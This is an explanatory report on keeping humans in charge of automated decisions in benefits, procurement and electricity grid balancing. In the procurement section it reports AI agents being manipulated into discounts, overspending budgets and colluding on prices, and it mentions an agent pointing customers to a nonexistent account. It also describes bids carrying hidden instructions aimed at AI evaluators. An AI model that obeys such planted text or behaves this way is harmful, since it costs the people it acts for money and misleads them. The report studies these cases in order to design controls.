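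Average accuracy can rise even as some claimants become worse off. In a hypothetical example, caseworkers alone answer 75 per cent of questions correctly. With a chatbot, they get 90 per cent right when it is correct and 45 per cent when it is wrong. If the chatbot is correct on 80 per cent of questions, their overall accuracy rises to 81 per cent. Out of 1,000 questions, they get 120 more right where the chatbot is correct and 60 more wrong where it isn't. The claimants affected by those 60 errors would have been better off without the chatbot. An agency should therefore include deliberately wrong chatbot answers in its own trial and report caseworkers' accuracy separately for when the chatbot is right and when it is wrong.

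Screen design may reduce the damage from wrong AI recommendations. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants picked the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, those whose screen helped them weigh the evidence for the possible provisions were 28 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a conventional recommendation with an explanation. The participants weren't caseworkers, but matching facts to a legal provision is also a large part of a caseworker's job.

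### May a machine grant but never refuse?

Allowing a machine to approve claims but never turn them down would settle many of these questions. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, applies a version of this rule to humanitarian aid, where software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". He has so far trained his model only on a synthetic population, so the case for the rule depends on the reasoning behind it, not on results from real use.

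The main reason is that a wrongful refusal usually does the most harm. Someone wrongly refused may be unable to pay for food or rent, while a wrongful grant costs the agency money that it can often absorb. The rule would have prevented both MiDAS and Robodebt, as long as it treated reclaiming money as a refusal.

The first objection is that a wrongful grant can turn into a debt. A claimant overpaid by £300 a month for a year owes £3,600, and may have given up extra work because the benefit seemed secure. If the agency reclaims the money, the software's error has only postponed the harm and made it larger.

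The agency can meet this objection by writing off debts that its own errors cause, unless the claimant knew about the mistake. Australian social security law already requires this where the error was solely the government's and the person received the money in good faith. In the UK, the government may recover overpayments of Universal Credit that its own officials caused, but it can choose not to. A British agency that lets software grant claims on its own should not recover overpayments caused by the software's mistakes. The cost then falls on the body that chose the software and set its cap, which gives that body a reason to check the grants.

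Waiting is a harder problem, because software that can't refuse a claim can still leave it in a queue, and for someone without money an undecided claim is much like a refusal. In October 2025 about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals, according to the national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. HeadTopics reports that by June 2026 over 106,000 people were waiting for the level of home care the government had already approved, and more than 6,400 had died in the queue. Many of those who died were very old or ill and might have died anyway. Still, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists long waits among the causes of faster decline.

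A small staff shortage creates a long queue over time. If 600 claims a day need an official's decision and the staff can decide only 550, the queue grows by 50 a day. After 220 working days it holds 11,000 claims, and a new claim waits 20 working days. Officials therefore need a legal deadline, and something has to happen when they miss it.

A provisional payment is the best default when a claim is still undecided at the deadline. Suppose 1,000 claims, each worth £400 a month, are in this position and officials will eventually grant 80 per cent of them. Paying all of them costs £400,000 a month, of which £320,000 goes to people who were entitled to it and £80,000 to people who weren't. The agency can reduce the £80,000 by hiring more officials, but it shouldn't reclaim the money from anyone who told the truth. It should withhold provisional payment where there is specific evidence of a false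 identity, or fraudsters will try to keep their claims undecided until the deadline.

The rule also fails if "grant" includes paying less than the person should get. The aged care tool does much of its harm by approving people at too low a level. A ranking can have the same effect without refusing anyone. Nowak cites Togo's Novissi programme, which used phone data to find poor rural households and missed 53 per cent of those it was meant to reach. To protect people in these cases, the rule must treat a smaller award than the person claimed, a lower priority or a shorter period of payment as a partial refusal.

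A subtler problem is that quick grants will go to people with simple circumstances. Someone with one employer and a steady wage gets an answer in minutes, while someone with three casual jobs waits for an official. The agency can't remove this difference completely, but it can publish waiting times for both groups and move staff to the slower queue as automation frees them.

One exception to the rule is reasonable. If a claimant has confirmed that she is 17 and the law sets the minimum age at 18, the software could refuse the claim alone, provided that she can dispute the fact and reach an official free of charge. An immediate refusal lets her look for other help. The exception shouldn't cover a database record that she hasn't confirmed.

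The rule is sound with these additions, but it is no longer simple. An agency that adopts the rule without them will make faster payments in easy cases but create debts and queues in the rest.

### Notices and appeals people can use

The official who decides a refusal will sometimes be wrong too, so the claimant needs enough information to find the mistake. "Your earnings were above the limit" is too vague for that. A usable notice gives the earnings the agency counted, the employer, the dates, the source of the record, the rule and the calculation. If the notice lists "£900 from Hill Bakery, 1 to 31 March", a claimant who never worked there can spot the error at once.

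Chaney proposes that agencies tell people whenever automation contributed to a decision, give reasons in plain English, and supply a technical explanation on request. The plain-English reasons matter most, because few claimants could use an algorithm's weights. But an adviser with 50 similar cases could use the weights, and might find a fault that the cases share.

The notice also has to reach the person. After MiDAS, an agency should treat silence as a sign that it may not have. Before the agency stops or reclaims a payment, it should try a second channel, such as a letter or a phone call, and an official should confirm that the person had a real chance to reply.

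In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it ends a person's benefits, because someone without other income can't easily fight the decision afterwards. The same reasoning supports continuing existing payments until an appeal is over. A new claim has no payment to continue, so the appeal needs a short deadline for a decision, and provisional payments should be available to people in hardship.

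Whoever hears the appeal must be able to look at the original evidence and change the outcome. Chaney writes that reviewers in aged care can only reassess the person and run the tool again, and that this can take up to 90 days. If the formula is wrong, running it again with the same answers produces the same mistake. She wants an external review that can remake high-risk decisions by hand.

Agencies may worry that good notices will bring more appeals than they can handle. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the consultant Tom Loosemore expects people's own AI agents to write appeals at almost no cost. He notes that UK benefit appeals have risen by over 60 per cent since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefits appeared, though the timing doesn't prove that the tools caused the rise. Some of the new appeals will come from people who had good cases before but gave up on the paperwork. An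 agency can use software to sort appeals and gather the files, but it should budget for more people to decide the appeals.

An agency can also reduce the number of appeals by learning from the ones it loses. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaged income couldn't prove a debt under Robodebt. The government didn't challenge those rulings in court, and it kept using the same method on everyone else for more than two years. When a claimant wins because of a faulty rule or record, the agency should stop using that rule or record, search for everyone else affected, and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

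## Decisions in public procurement

Procurement errors are harder to notice than a stopped benefit payment. Few taxpayers notice when a council pays too much for laptops, and a firm that loses a contract seldom sees the winning bid. The spending limits that officials already work under are a good model for limits on software that makes purchases.

### The contracting officer's warrant

US agencies issue each contracting officer a warrant by name, which states the limit on what that officer may sign. One officer's warrant may be capped at a few hundred thousand dollars, while a senior colleague's has no limit. If an officer signs above the limit, the agreement generally doesn't bind the government unless someone with enough authority ratifies it later. Agencies also let other staff make small purchases, usually by card, up to a threshold that rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025.

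An agency can write the same sort of limit for software, covering the goods, the suppliers, the amount per order and an expiry date. The software can't hold the warrant, because it can't be held accountable for a purchase. A named officer should delegate part of their authority to it and be accountable for the orders it places. Officers may reasonably refuse to be accountable for thousands of orders they never saw, so the agency must let them lower the software's limits or switch it off without asking permission.

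Suppliers can ask to see an officer's warrant but have no way to see a limit set in an agency's software, so they need some protection. The agency should tell them what its software may order, and honour any order that appears to be within those limits.

### From market research to award

*AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites an OECD mapping of AI in government procurement, in which 54 per cent of models supported planning and other work before a tender, 31 per cent supported the tender itself and 4 per cent assisted operations. The table shows a proposed division of authority for the whole purchase.

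| Stage | What the system may do alone | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Find products and suppliers, compare published prices | Decides what to buy and whom to invite |
| Supplier checks | Search registers, ask for missing documents | Decides whether to exclude a firm |
| Bid evaluation | Check that bids are complete, calculate price scores | Scores quality |
| Award | Prepare the record and the notices | Chooses the winner and signs |
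| Small orders | Order listed goods from approved suppliers, within caps | Sets the caps and handles exceptions |
| Contract review | Sort contracts by value and end date, flag some for attention | Decides whether to cancel |

Market research can exclude suppliers even though it commits no money. If the software misses a small local firm, that firm may never learn that there was a contract to bid for. Before inviting bids, an officer should compare the software's list with past bidders and a trade directory. The officer should also check the draft specification for needless requirements, since a single one can rule out every firm but one.

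Software can search tax, insolvency and exclusion registers faster than a clerk when checking suppliers. A match may belong to another company with a similar name, so the supplier should get a chance to correct it before an official decides whether to exclude them.

In bid evaluation, a small error in judging quality can decide the contract. Suppose price counts for 40 points and quality for 60, and the price score is 40 times the lowest price divided by the bidder's price. Firm A bids £1 million and earns 70 per cent for quality, while firm B bids £1.1 million and earns 78 per cent. A gets 40 + 42 = 82 points and B gets 36.4 + 46.8 = 83.2, so B wins. If AI software marks B's quality at 75 per cent instead, B's total falls to 81.4 and A wins. A difference of three percentage points in a quality score is unsurprising, so a panel that sees the software's marks first has little reason to question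 them.

The panel should therefore record its own quality scores before it sees any ranking from the software. The software can still help by finding the pages that deal with each criterion. A procurement expert Brojka interviewed suggested that AI could also give evaluators guiding questions to make their assessments more objective.

A person should make the award. *Keeping Humans in Command* (Roe and Turnipseed, 2026) argues that US rules already require this because they class such decisions as inherently governmental. The rules were originally meant to stop agencies from handing these decisions to contractors, so applying them to software is an inference, though a sensible one. The paper also cites recent bid protest rulings that require the official who selects the winner to make an independent assessment that goes beyond the evaluators' work. An official who approves an AI system's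 ranking without assessing the bids would struggle to meet that standard.

### Albania's "AI minister"

Albania's government announced a far bolder arrangement in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a chatbot on the e-Albania services portal, as a cabinet member in charge of overseeing all public procurement contracts. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Firstpost reported that responsibility for awarding tenders would move from ministries to the AI "step-by-step".

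There is no public record of Diella evaluating or awarding a tender since then. Its visible work is on the portal, where 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* credits it with over three million interactions and 160,000 sealed documents. The same article describes procurement as a new task. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency, Reida Kashta, said the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

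The plan has also become more cautious. In November 2026 Rama said work was about to start on a new electronic procurement system. Diella would assemble each firm's file from more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the examination of bids. Humans would still make the decisions, according to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported him saying that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually, "contrary to what was said at the beginning".

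Albania's Constitutional Court has partly answered the question of who is responsible. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament had challenged the decrees that put Rama in charge of setting up the virtual minister, Diella. The court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It held that Diella was a platform without legal personality and that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. Responsibility for anything an authority does through AI stays with the body or official that holds the legal power, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

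The ruling is narrow because the court didn't examine the merits. It found that the decrees addressed one person and set no general rule, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers. Two judges dissented. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they argued that only a natural person can be a minister, since a minister bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image.

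If a ministry awards a contract on Diella's advice, the ministry answers for the award, but it is less clear who answers for a fault in the software. Brojka points out that Albania's 2024 procurement amendments allow AI at several stages, from drafting tender documents to monitoring contracts, without naming the institution liable when the AI goes wrong. The ministry and the software's supplier could each blame the other. Albania could resolve much of this uncertainty by naming one official responsible for each award, as a US warrant does.

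Rama originally argued that software can't take a bribe. That is true, but the people who write the specification, choose the training data and run the system still can. Brojka warns that a model trained on corrupt past awards would keep favouring the same bidders and make the results look legitimate. Prosecutors now accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself to rig tenders.

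Ordinary reform may have done more than AI so far. By Rama's own figures, direct negotiation without prior notice fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, before any AI had evaluated a bid.

### Screening contracts at Veterans Affairs

In 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a tool that used language models to find contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The VA provides health care and benefits to veterans. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government, according to ProPublica. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel.

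The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly four pages. It extracted basic details from this text, then used it to judge whether the VA needed the service. A contract's first pages often consist of standard forms, so the model may not have received the description of the work.

The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A simple search for repeated values would have exposed the fault, and the VA's payment records would have been a safer source for the figures than a language model.

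The instructions were a deeper problem than the missing pages. Lavingia told the model to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and it flagged a contract for internet service, which hospitals need. ProPublica found that the prompt didn't define "core medical/benefits", the category it was supposed to protect. Giving the model the whole contract would not have fixed the instructions. It also would not have shown whether VA staff could take over a contractor's work, because that depends on who works at the hospital, and the contract doesn't contain that information.

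Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes and said VA staff later corrected them. Outsiders can't check how well the staff did so. ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA cancelled about 600 contracts overall without disclosing the AI's role, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. ProPublica reported that a review by Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 and found significant errors in the department's earlier lists.

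The VA can partly defend itself with these numbers. Even if all 655 had come from the tool's list, about 1,300 flagged contracts, or two-thirds, would have survived, so staff probably didn't accept every flag. But that doesn't show that anyone read the cancelled contracts properly. For each cancellation, the VA should have published the reason, the name of the officer who approved it and whether the AI had flagged the contract. It should also have asked the hospital that used the service, because hospital staff could have explained what the gene-sequencing device was for.

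### Flags for auditors

Brazil and Ukraine use flags more safely, because a flag there starts an inquiry rather than putting a contract on a list for cancellation. Alice, a tool from Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General, scans tender documents for signs of fraud or error and alerts auditors, who decide whether to investigate. The office has credited Alice with the suspension or cancellation of purchases worth billions of reais. That total doesn't measure savings, because an agency may correct a suspended tender and then buy much the same goods.

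Transparency International Ukraine, a non-governmental anti-corruption group, runs Dozorro to monitor tenders on Prozorro, the state's electronic procurement system. It trained a model on experts' assessments of past tenders. In 2018 it reported that the model had helped to find 26 per cent more tenders with an unjustified winner and 37 per cent more with an unjustified disqualification. These are the developer's own figures. People still have to check each tender and persuade the authorities to act.

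Even a good flagging tool is usually wrong about the tenders it flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tenders have a serious irregularity, and the tool flags 140 of them along with 490 (5 per cent) of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 22 per cent of its 630 flags are correct. An auditor checking flagged tenders would still find about 11 times as many irregularities as one checking the same number at random, where the rate is 2 per cent, but an agency that cancelled every flagged tender would be wrong nearly four times out of five.

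The tool may also miss the best-hidden fraud, particularly once officials learn what triggers a flag, so auditors should keep checking some unflagged tenders at random.

### Software that negotiates and buys

Some private firms let software go further and agree terms with suppliers. The best-documented case is Walmart, which used a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate with small suppliers that its buyers had no time for. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 article in Harvard Business Review by Van Hoek, DeWitt, Lacity and Johnson, describes a pilot in Canada with 89 suppliers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of them, against a target of 20 per cent. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 per cent and got longer to pay.

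Walmart managers helped write the article, and the baseline was low because many of these suppliers had standard terms that nobody had ever negotiated. Still, the design is sound because buyers limited the chatbot's authority by deciding in advance what it could offer and accept, and suppliers could refuse a deal.

A public body can adopt automated negotiation with suppliers only in part. It usually has to treat bidders equally, so it can't quietly give one of them better terms during a competition. Many governments also want to pay small firms quickly, and a chatbot that saves money by delaying payment would work against that policy. Automated negotiation better suits renewals and small orders where the law already permits direct talks. The agency should keep the payment terms fixed and let the software negotiate price, delivery and quantity.

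AI agents with more freedom have done worse. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, ordered it from wholesalers and set the prices. The shop lost money, partly because Claude let staff talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. At one point Claude told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

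Anthropic later used newer models and made the agent look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The shops then mostly stopped losing money. The change in procedure is encouraging for public bodies, which can impose procedures more easily than they can improve a model. But when the Wall Street Journal tested a version in its newsroom, reporters used forged company documents and other tricks to get goods for free, leaving the machine more than $1,000 in debt. Suppliers seeking public contracts have a much stronger motive to deceive a purchasing agent than the reporters did.

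Researchers have also tested agents that trade with each other. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft Research, customers' agents often took the first acceptable offer, which gave fast sellers a large advantage over better ones. Dishonest sellers could persuade some models to pay them. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had agents bargain over consumer goods. Stronger models got better deals, and some buying agents spent more than their budget.

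Public purchasing rules already deal with the first of these faults. Officials open bids only after the tender deadline has passed, so a fast bidder gains nothing. A small-order agent should likewise collect a set number of quotes before comparing any. The agency can prevent overspending by setting the budget in the payment system.

### Bids written for the machine

Bidders have long tailored their proposals to the evaluator, and consultants charge for advice on how to do it. An AI evaluator makes this much easier. If an agency scores bids with a widely available model, a firm can run hundreds of drafts through the same model and submit the one that scores highest, even though that draft may describe exactly the same service as the others.

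Models may also favour machine-written text. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of items, including consumer products, where a person had written one description and a language model the other. The models preferred the machine-written description more often than human judges did. A small builder that writes its own bid could therefore lose points to an equally skilled rival that uses AI to write its bid.

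Some bidders will cheat outright, and one way to do so is to hide instructions to the AI in a bid. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, apparently in white or tiny text, telling AI reviewers to give a good review. The agency should reduce each bid to its visible text before any model processes it, and treat hidden instructions as grounds for an official to consider exclusion.

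A bid that has merely been polished is harder to detect, but the agency can test its evaluator before the competition. Staff take old bids, rewrite them without changing the price, the people or the method, and score them again. If the rewriting raises the quality score from 75 to 78 per cent, it could have changed the winner in the example above, so the score isn't fit to influence an award. Interviews, site visits and calls to past clients are also more useful than they used to be, because bidders can now produce good prose so easily.

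A related problem arises when the same model both writes a bid and evaluates it. Roe and Turnipseed describe an "AI-to-AI procurement paradox", in which government software evaluates proposals that industry software wrote, and human judgement may come too late to matter. If a model leaves the cost of training staff out of a bid, it may also fail to detect the omission during evaluation. Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes.

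An AI supervisor has the same weakness. In Project Vend's later phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeping agent an AI chief executive to keep it disciplined, but the chief executive approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. A fixed price floor would have been cheaper and more reliable.

Rival bidders may also use the same model to set their prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. A public buyer who received several similar bids might take the similarity as evidence of a fair price. Officers should compare the bids with an estimate they prepared before the tender and with what other public bodies paid.

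### Forty orders a day

Caps on small orders need to reflect how fast software can spend. A person with a £10,000 limit might sign two or three orders a day, and a colleague would probably notice anything strange. Suppose software with the same limit can place 40 orders a day, and a fault goes undetected for three days, perhaps over a long weekend. The agency could lose

40 × £10,000 × 3 = £1.2 million.

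A daily cap of £50,000 reduces the greatest possible loss from a three-day fault to 3 × £50,000 = £150,000. In general, if the software can place *n* orders a day of up to *c* each, and daily spending is capped at *D*, a fault lasting *t* days can cost at most *t* times the smaller of *nc* and *D*. The actual loss should be lower if the agency can cancel orders or return the goods.

A daily cap of £50,000 need not interrupt ordinary work. If a typical order is £900, 40 orders come to £36,000. On an unusually busy day, the software should hold any orders that would exceed the cap for an officer. Finding faults sooner also limits losses, since a fault that staff catch within a day can cost no more than £50,000. The agency could also stop the software from buying at weekends, when no staff are there to notice a fault.

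The agency has to apply the daily cap to the combined spending of all its purchasing software. If ten departments each run a purchasing agent with its own £50,000 cap, one fault in the shared software can cost £1.5 million in three days, more than the single agent could have lost without a daily cap. The daily cap also doesn't stop slower losses, since software that wastes £45,000 a day stays under it and wastes £900,000 in 20 working days. A monthly cap and regular checks on a sample of orders would limit these losses. A person should review any new supplier or changed bank account, regardless of the amount.

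Splitting an order is the obvious way around a cap on each purchase. US rules forbid officials from breaking up a purchase to stay under a threshold, but software might do so without a dishonest purpose. If an agent has to buy 60 laptops and the payment system rejects a single order for £60,000, the agent may try ten at a time. All six £10,000 orders would pass the cap on each purchase, and the daily cap would only spread them over two days.

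The payment system should add up orders for similar goods over, say, 30 days and compare the total with the cap on a single purchase. It should match orders by the type of goods and the office that requested them, since an agent could otherwise avoid the cap by splitting an order for laptops among three suppliers. Some matching orders will be legitimate, as when an office needs more paper than it expected, and an officer can approve those quickly. Once the system has rejected an order for being too large, any similar order from the same office should go to an officer, even if it is for a single laptop.

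## Balancing the electricity grid

Purchasing software can hold an unusual order until an officer returns on Monday, but a grid operator can't delay correcting an imbalance. The wires store almost no energy, so the supply from power stations, batteries and imports has to match what customers are using at every moment. The *Balancing Roadmap* from Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, points out that forecasts are never completely accurate and that power stations can fail at any time. The operator therefore keeps balancing the grid by paying plant owners, battery owners or customers to produce or use a little more or less.

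A gap between supply and demand changes the grid's frequency. In Europe the current alternates at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz), in step with the spinning generators in large power stations. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the generators' energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Too much supply makes the frequency rise.

Just after a sudden loss of *P* gigawatts of generation, the frequency falls by about 50*P*/(2*E*) hertz a second, where *E* is the energy in the spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds. If a one-gigawatt power station fails when *E* is 120, the frequency falls by about 0.2 hertz a second. If nothing else responds, it reaches 48.8 hertz in about six seconds, and British relays start cutting off customers.

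On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike in Britain, an offshore wind farm and part of a gas power station stopped supplying power almost together, and the grid's frequency fell to 48.8 hertz in little more than a minute. Relays disconnected about a million customers without anyone's approval. Waiting for approval could have left many more people without power.

### Four layers of control

Grid operators divide the work by how soon each correction is needed. In the first seconds, equipment responds automatically. A battery that sells frequency response measures the frequency at its own connection and raises its output in proportion to any drop. Such equipment has to respond within half a minute in Switzerland, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Private funding puts Switzerland’s largest grid-stabilising ‘megabattery’ into action*. Britain's fastest service has to respond within about a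 second. Engineers decide beforehand how much response to buy and how strongly the equipment should react.

Next comes automatic generation control, in which a central computer sends new targets to power stations every few seconds. In continental Europe it works from a simple formula:

error = (actual exports − planned exports) + *K* × (frequency − 50),

where *K* is a fixed number of megawatts per hertz. If a country exports 100 megawatts less than planned, the frequency is 49.98 and *K* is 1,000, the error is −100 − 20 = −120. The computer then raises output until it has made up the missing 120 megawatts. No part of this is machine learning, and an engineer can check it with a calculator. Britain has no national controller of this type and relies on frequency response and on instructions from its control room.

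Those instructions make up the third layer, dispatch, which sets what particular plants and batteries do over the next few minutes. The fourth layer is planning, in which engineers decide hours ahead which plants should be running and agree days or months ahead when a line can close for maintenance.

| Layer | Time available | What acts | Where a person can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response | Under a second to 30 seconds | Equipment that measures the frequency itself | Only in advance, by setting amounts and limits |
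| Automatic generation control | A few seconds to 15 minutes | A central computer with a fixed formula | In advance; an engineer can also suspend it |
| Dispatch | Under a minute to an hour | Engineers and optimisers | On each batch of instructions, seldom on each one |
| Planning | Hours to months | Engineers with forecasts and simulations | On every plan |

For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud as they worked at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Uncertainty fell and time pressure rose as real time approached, so planning leaves the most time for review but relies on the least certain forecasts. The paper therefore proposes using AI differently at each stage. A day ahead, AI would explore several weather scenarios. During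 the day, it would help to prepare a staggered set of plans, and after a sudden failure it would search for one workable plan within five minutes. Koster and colleagues haven't yet tested this proposal.

The staggered plans suggest a way for people to approve actions in advance, while they have time to consider them. At noon an engineer could approve an instruction such as "if this line passes 95 per cent of its rating, lower the output of these two wind farms by 50 megawatts each". If the line passes that level at six o'clock, software can carry out the instruction within seconds.

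### Bulk dispatch at NESO

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) does much of its balancing in the dispatch layer, where power stations, batteries and some large customers submit prices for raising or lowering their output, and the control room accepts the offers it needs. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports that the control room took over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds.

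The number of instructions has grown because small batteries have joined a system designed for a few large power stations. An engineer can replace the output of a failed 500-megawatt plant with one instruction to another large plant, but would need 25 instructions to get the same power from 20-megawatt batteries.

Since December 2023, NESO has addressed this with bulk dispatch. The control room specifies the energy it needs, and software finds the cheapest set of batteries and small generators to supply it and issues the instructions together. NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025) calls the process "semi-automated" and gives an example in which seven button clicks replaced 600. If all the actions in June had been grouped into batches of 40, an engineer would have had nearly nine minutes for each batch.

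The engineer still decides how much energy the grid needs, when it needs it, and whether to use the tool, while the software chooses the units. In a version that NESO added in October 2025, the engineer selects units from a list in price order, and the software only writes and sends the instructions. This takes more effort, but it helps when the engineer has to work around a congested line.

A third tool, fast dispatch, finds a set of batteries in under ten seconds when the frequency needs immediate correction. Pausing to compare the options would lose that speed, so an engineer's approval adds little. A cap on the megawatts in any one batch would protect the grid better.

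All this software uses optimisation. In simplified form, it calculates an amount *x* to take from each unit, at price *p*, to minimise the total of *px* while meeting the grid's needs exactly and keeping each unit within its limits on power and speed of change. People write the rules, and the program doesn't learn them from past decisions. National dispatch optimisation, which NESO planned to move to its new platform in December 2025, does this for the whole country every five minutes. It produces advice for each zone, which engineers use when they issue instructions.

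An optimiser can still give poor advice for reasons the engineer can't see. If the program runs out of time, it returns the best answer so far, which may leave out a unit that belongs in the cheapest solution. NESO's *Dispatch Decision Intelligence* (2025) describes a project that looked for units left out in this way. The project also tried starting each run from the previous answer. This was slightly faster in 48 per cent of cases, needed complex extra processing in 16 per cent, and was slightly slower in the rest.

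The same project built a tool that gives a reason for each instruction, such as a unit's price or how quickly it can change output. These reasons are easier to verify than a neural network's because the tool compares the unit's data with written constraints. Some decisions are still hard to explain because they depend on a chain of future steps, as when an optimiser holds back a cheap battery to save its energy for later.

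Bulk dispatch also makes the fallback harder to operate. When the platform is down, engineers give instructions by telephone, which is impractical for large numbers of small units. NESO estimates that each two-hour outage costs £700,000. The first version of the platform ran in a single data centre. Its replacement, which NESO scheduled for November 2025, runs in several and should need no planned outages.

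### Why some skips are necessary

Battery owners have long complained that the control room passes them over for more expensive gas plants. Leading developers made this complaint in an open letter in 2024, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. NESO measures this with a skip rate, the share of the energy needed that cheaper available units could have supplied but didn't.

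NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) explains the skip rate with 11 offers of one megawatt-hour each, numbered from the cheapest. The control room needs five and takes 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. It skips 3 and 4, which are two of the five cheapest, so the skip rate is 40 per cent. But unit 3 may have been holding power back for frequency response, and the engineer may have taken unit 6 or 9 to prepare it for the same service. Leaving out unit 3 and that more expensive unit reduces the number needed to four. The cheapest four are now 1, 2, 4 and 5, and only unit 4 was skipped, so the rate falls to 25 per cent although the engineer's decisions are the same.

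Dyke reports that the overall rate fell from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent in December, and credits many small changes, including better data and new software. The weather may have differed between those two months, so half-years are a fairer comparison. ESS News reports that the rate for batteries averaged 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 38 per cent in the first half of 2026. NESO is clearly using batteries more consistently than before. The energy it dispatches from them has also risen more than tenfold since December 2023, though part of that growth reflects new batteries.

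A skip rate of zero would be dangerous because engineers need to keep some plant in reserve in case a power station fails. A cheap battery also can't help customers if the line between them is full. NESO has found that frequency response and the division of the country into zones strongly affect the rate. An engineer may accept an expensive unit in one zone while a cheaper one is idle in another. Reserve and wind forecasts have a moderate effect. In January 2026 NESO was still examining the effect of engineers' own discretion, and had yet to test whether they skip small units because instructing them by hand takes longer.

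Managers should therefore be careful about using the skip rate to judge staff. An engineer who rejects the cheapest option because a storm is approaching may be making the kind of override that a person is there to make, but the decision still raises the rate. Recording a reason for each skip would help, but only if someone else can check the reasons. NESO's predecessor, National Grid ESO, kept such a record and reported in its *Dispatch Transparency Event Q&A* that the actions it couldn't explain were consistently below 1 per cent of the monthly total. That figure counts actions while the skip rate measures energy, so the two aren't directly comparable. The operator had also assigned the reasons itself, and the battery owners didn't find them persuasive.

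### Trials of AI advisers

Most AI that energy companies have used so far makes forecasts, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. NESO wants to go further with Volta, a group of projects on scheduling, prediction and testing. The largest is the Grand Optimiser, a partnership with Tapestry, which belongs to Alphabet's innovation lab. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists the project's planned results as a system design, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the screens. A working dispatcher would come later, so the project provides no evidence yet of how well AI can balance the British grid.

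TenneT already has a tool in its control room, GridOptions, for dealing with congestion, which occurs when total supply matches demand but too much power flows through one part of the grid. The tool recommends switching actions that reroute power through the substations. These actions cost little because TenneT doesn't have to pay a power station to change its output, but there are many to choose from. Just 20 switches with two positions each have more than a million combinations. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues say in *GridOptions Tool* that operators therefore leave most of this flexibility unused.

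GridOptions searches for a varied set of good plans instead of a single best one. It shows the case for and against each, and the operator decides and carries out the switching. This should discourage operators from accepting the first suggestion, though they can still do so when in a hurry.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. They scored 90 out of 100 on average, and nobody failed a task, although two needed help several times. Trust averaged 69. Three operators then tried larger tasks and rated the tool's usability at 92 and its workload at zero. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first round, so the second set of scores probably makes the tool look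 better than it is.

The test shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they catch its mistakes, because Viebahn and colleagues included no cases in which the tool gave poor advice. They suggest including such cases in further tests. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing and see the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Experienced people can reasonably save time like this, but they would miss an unusual switch in a familiar-looking plan, so this deserves a follow-up.

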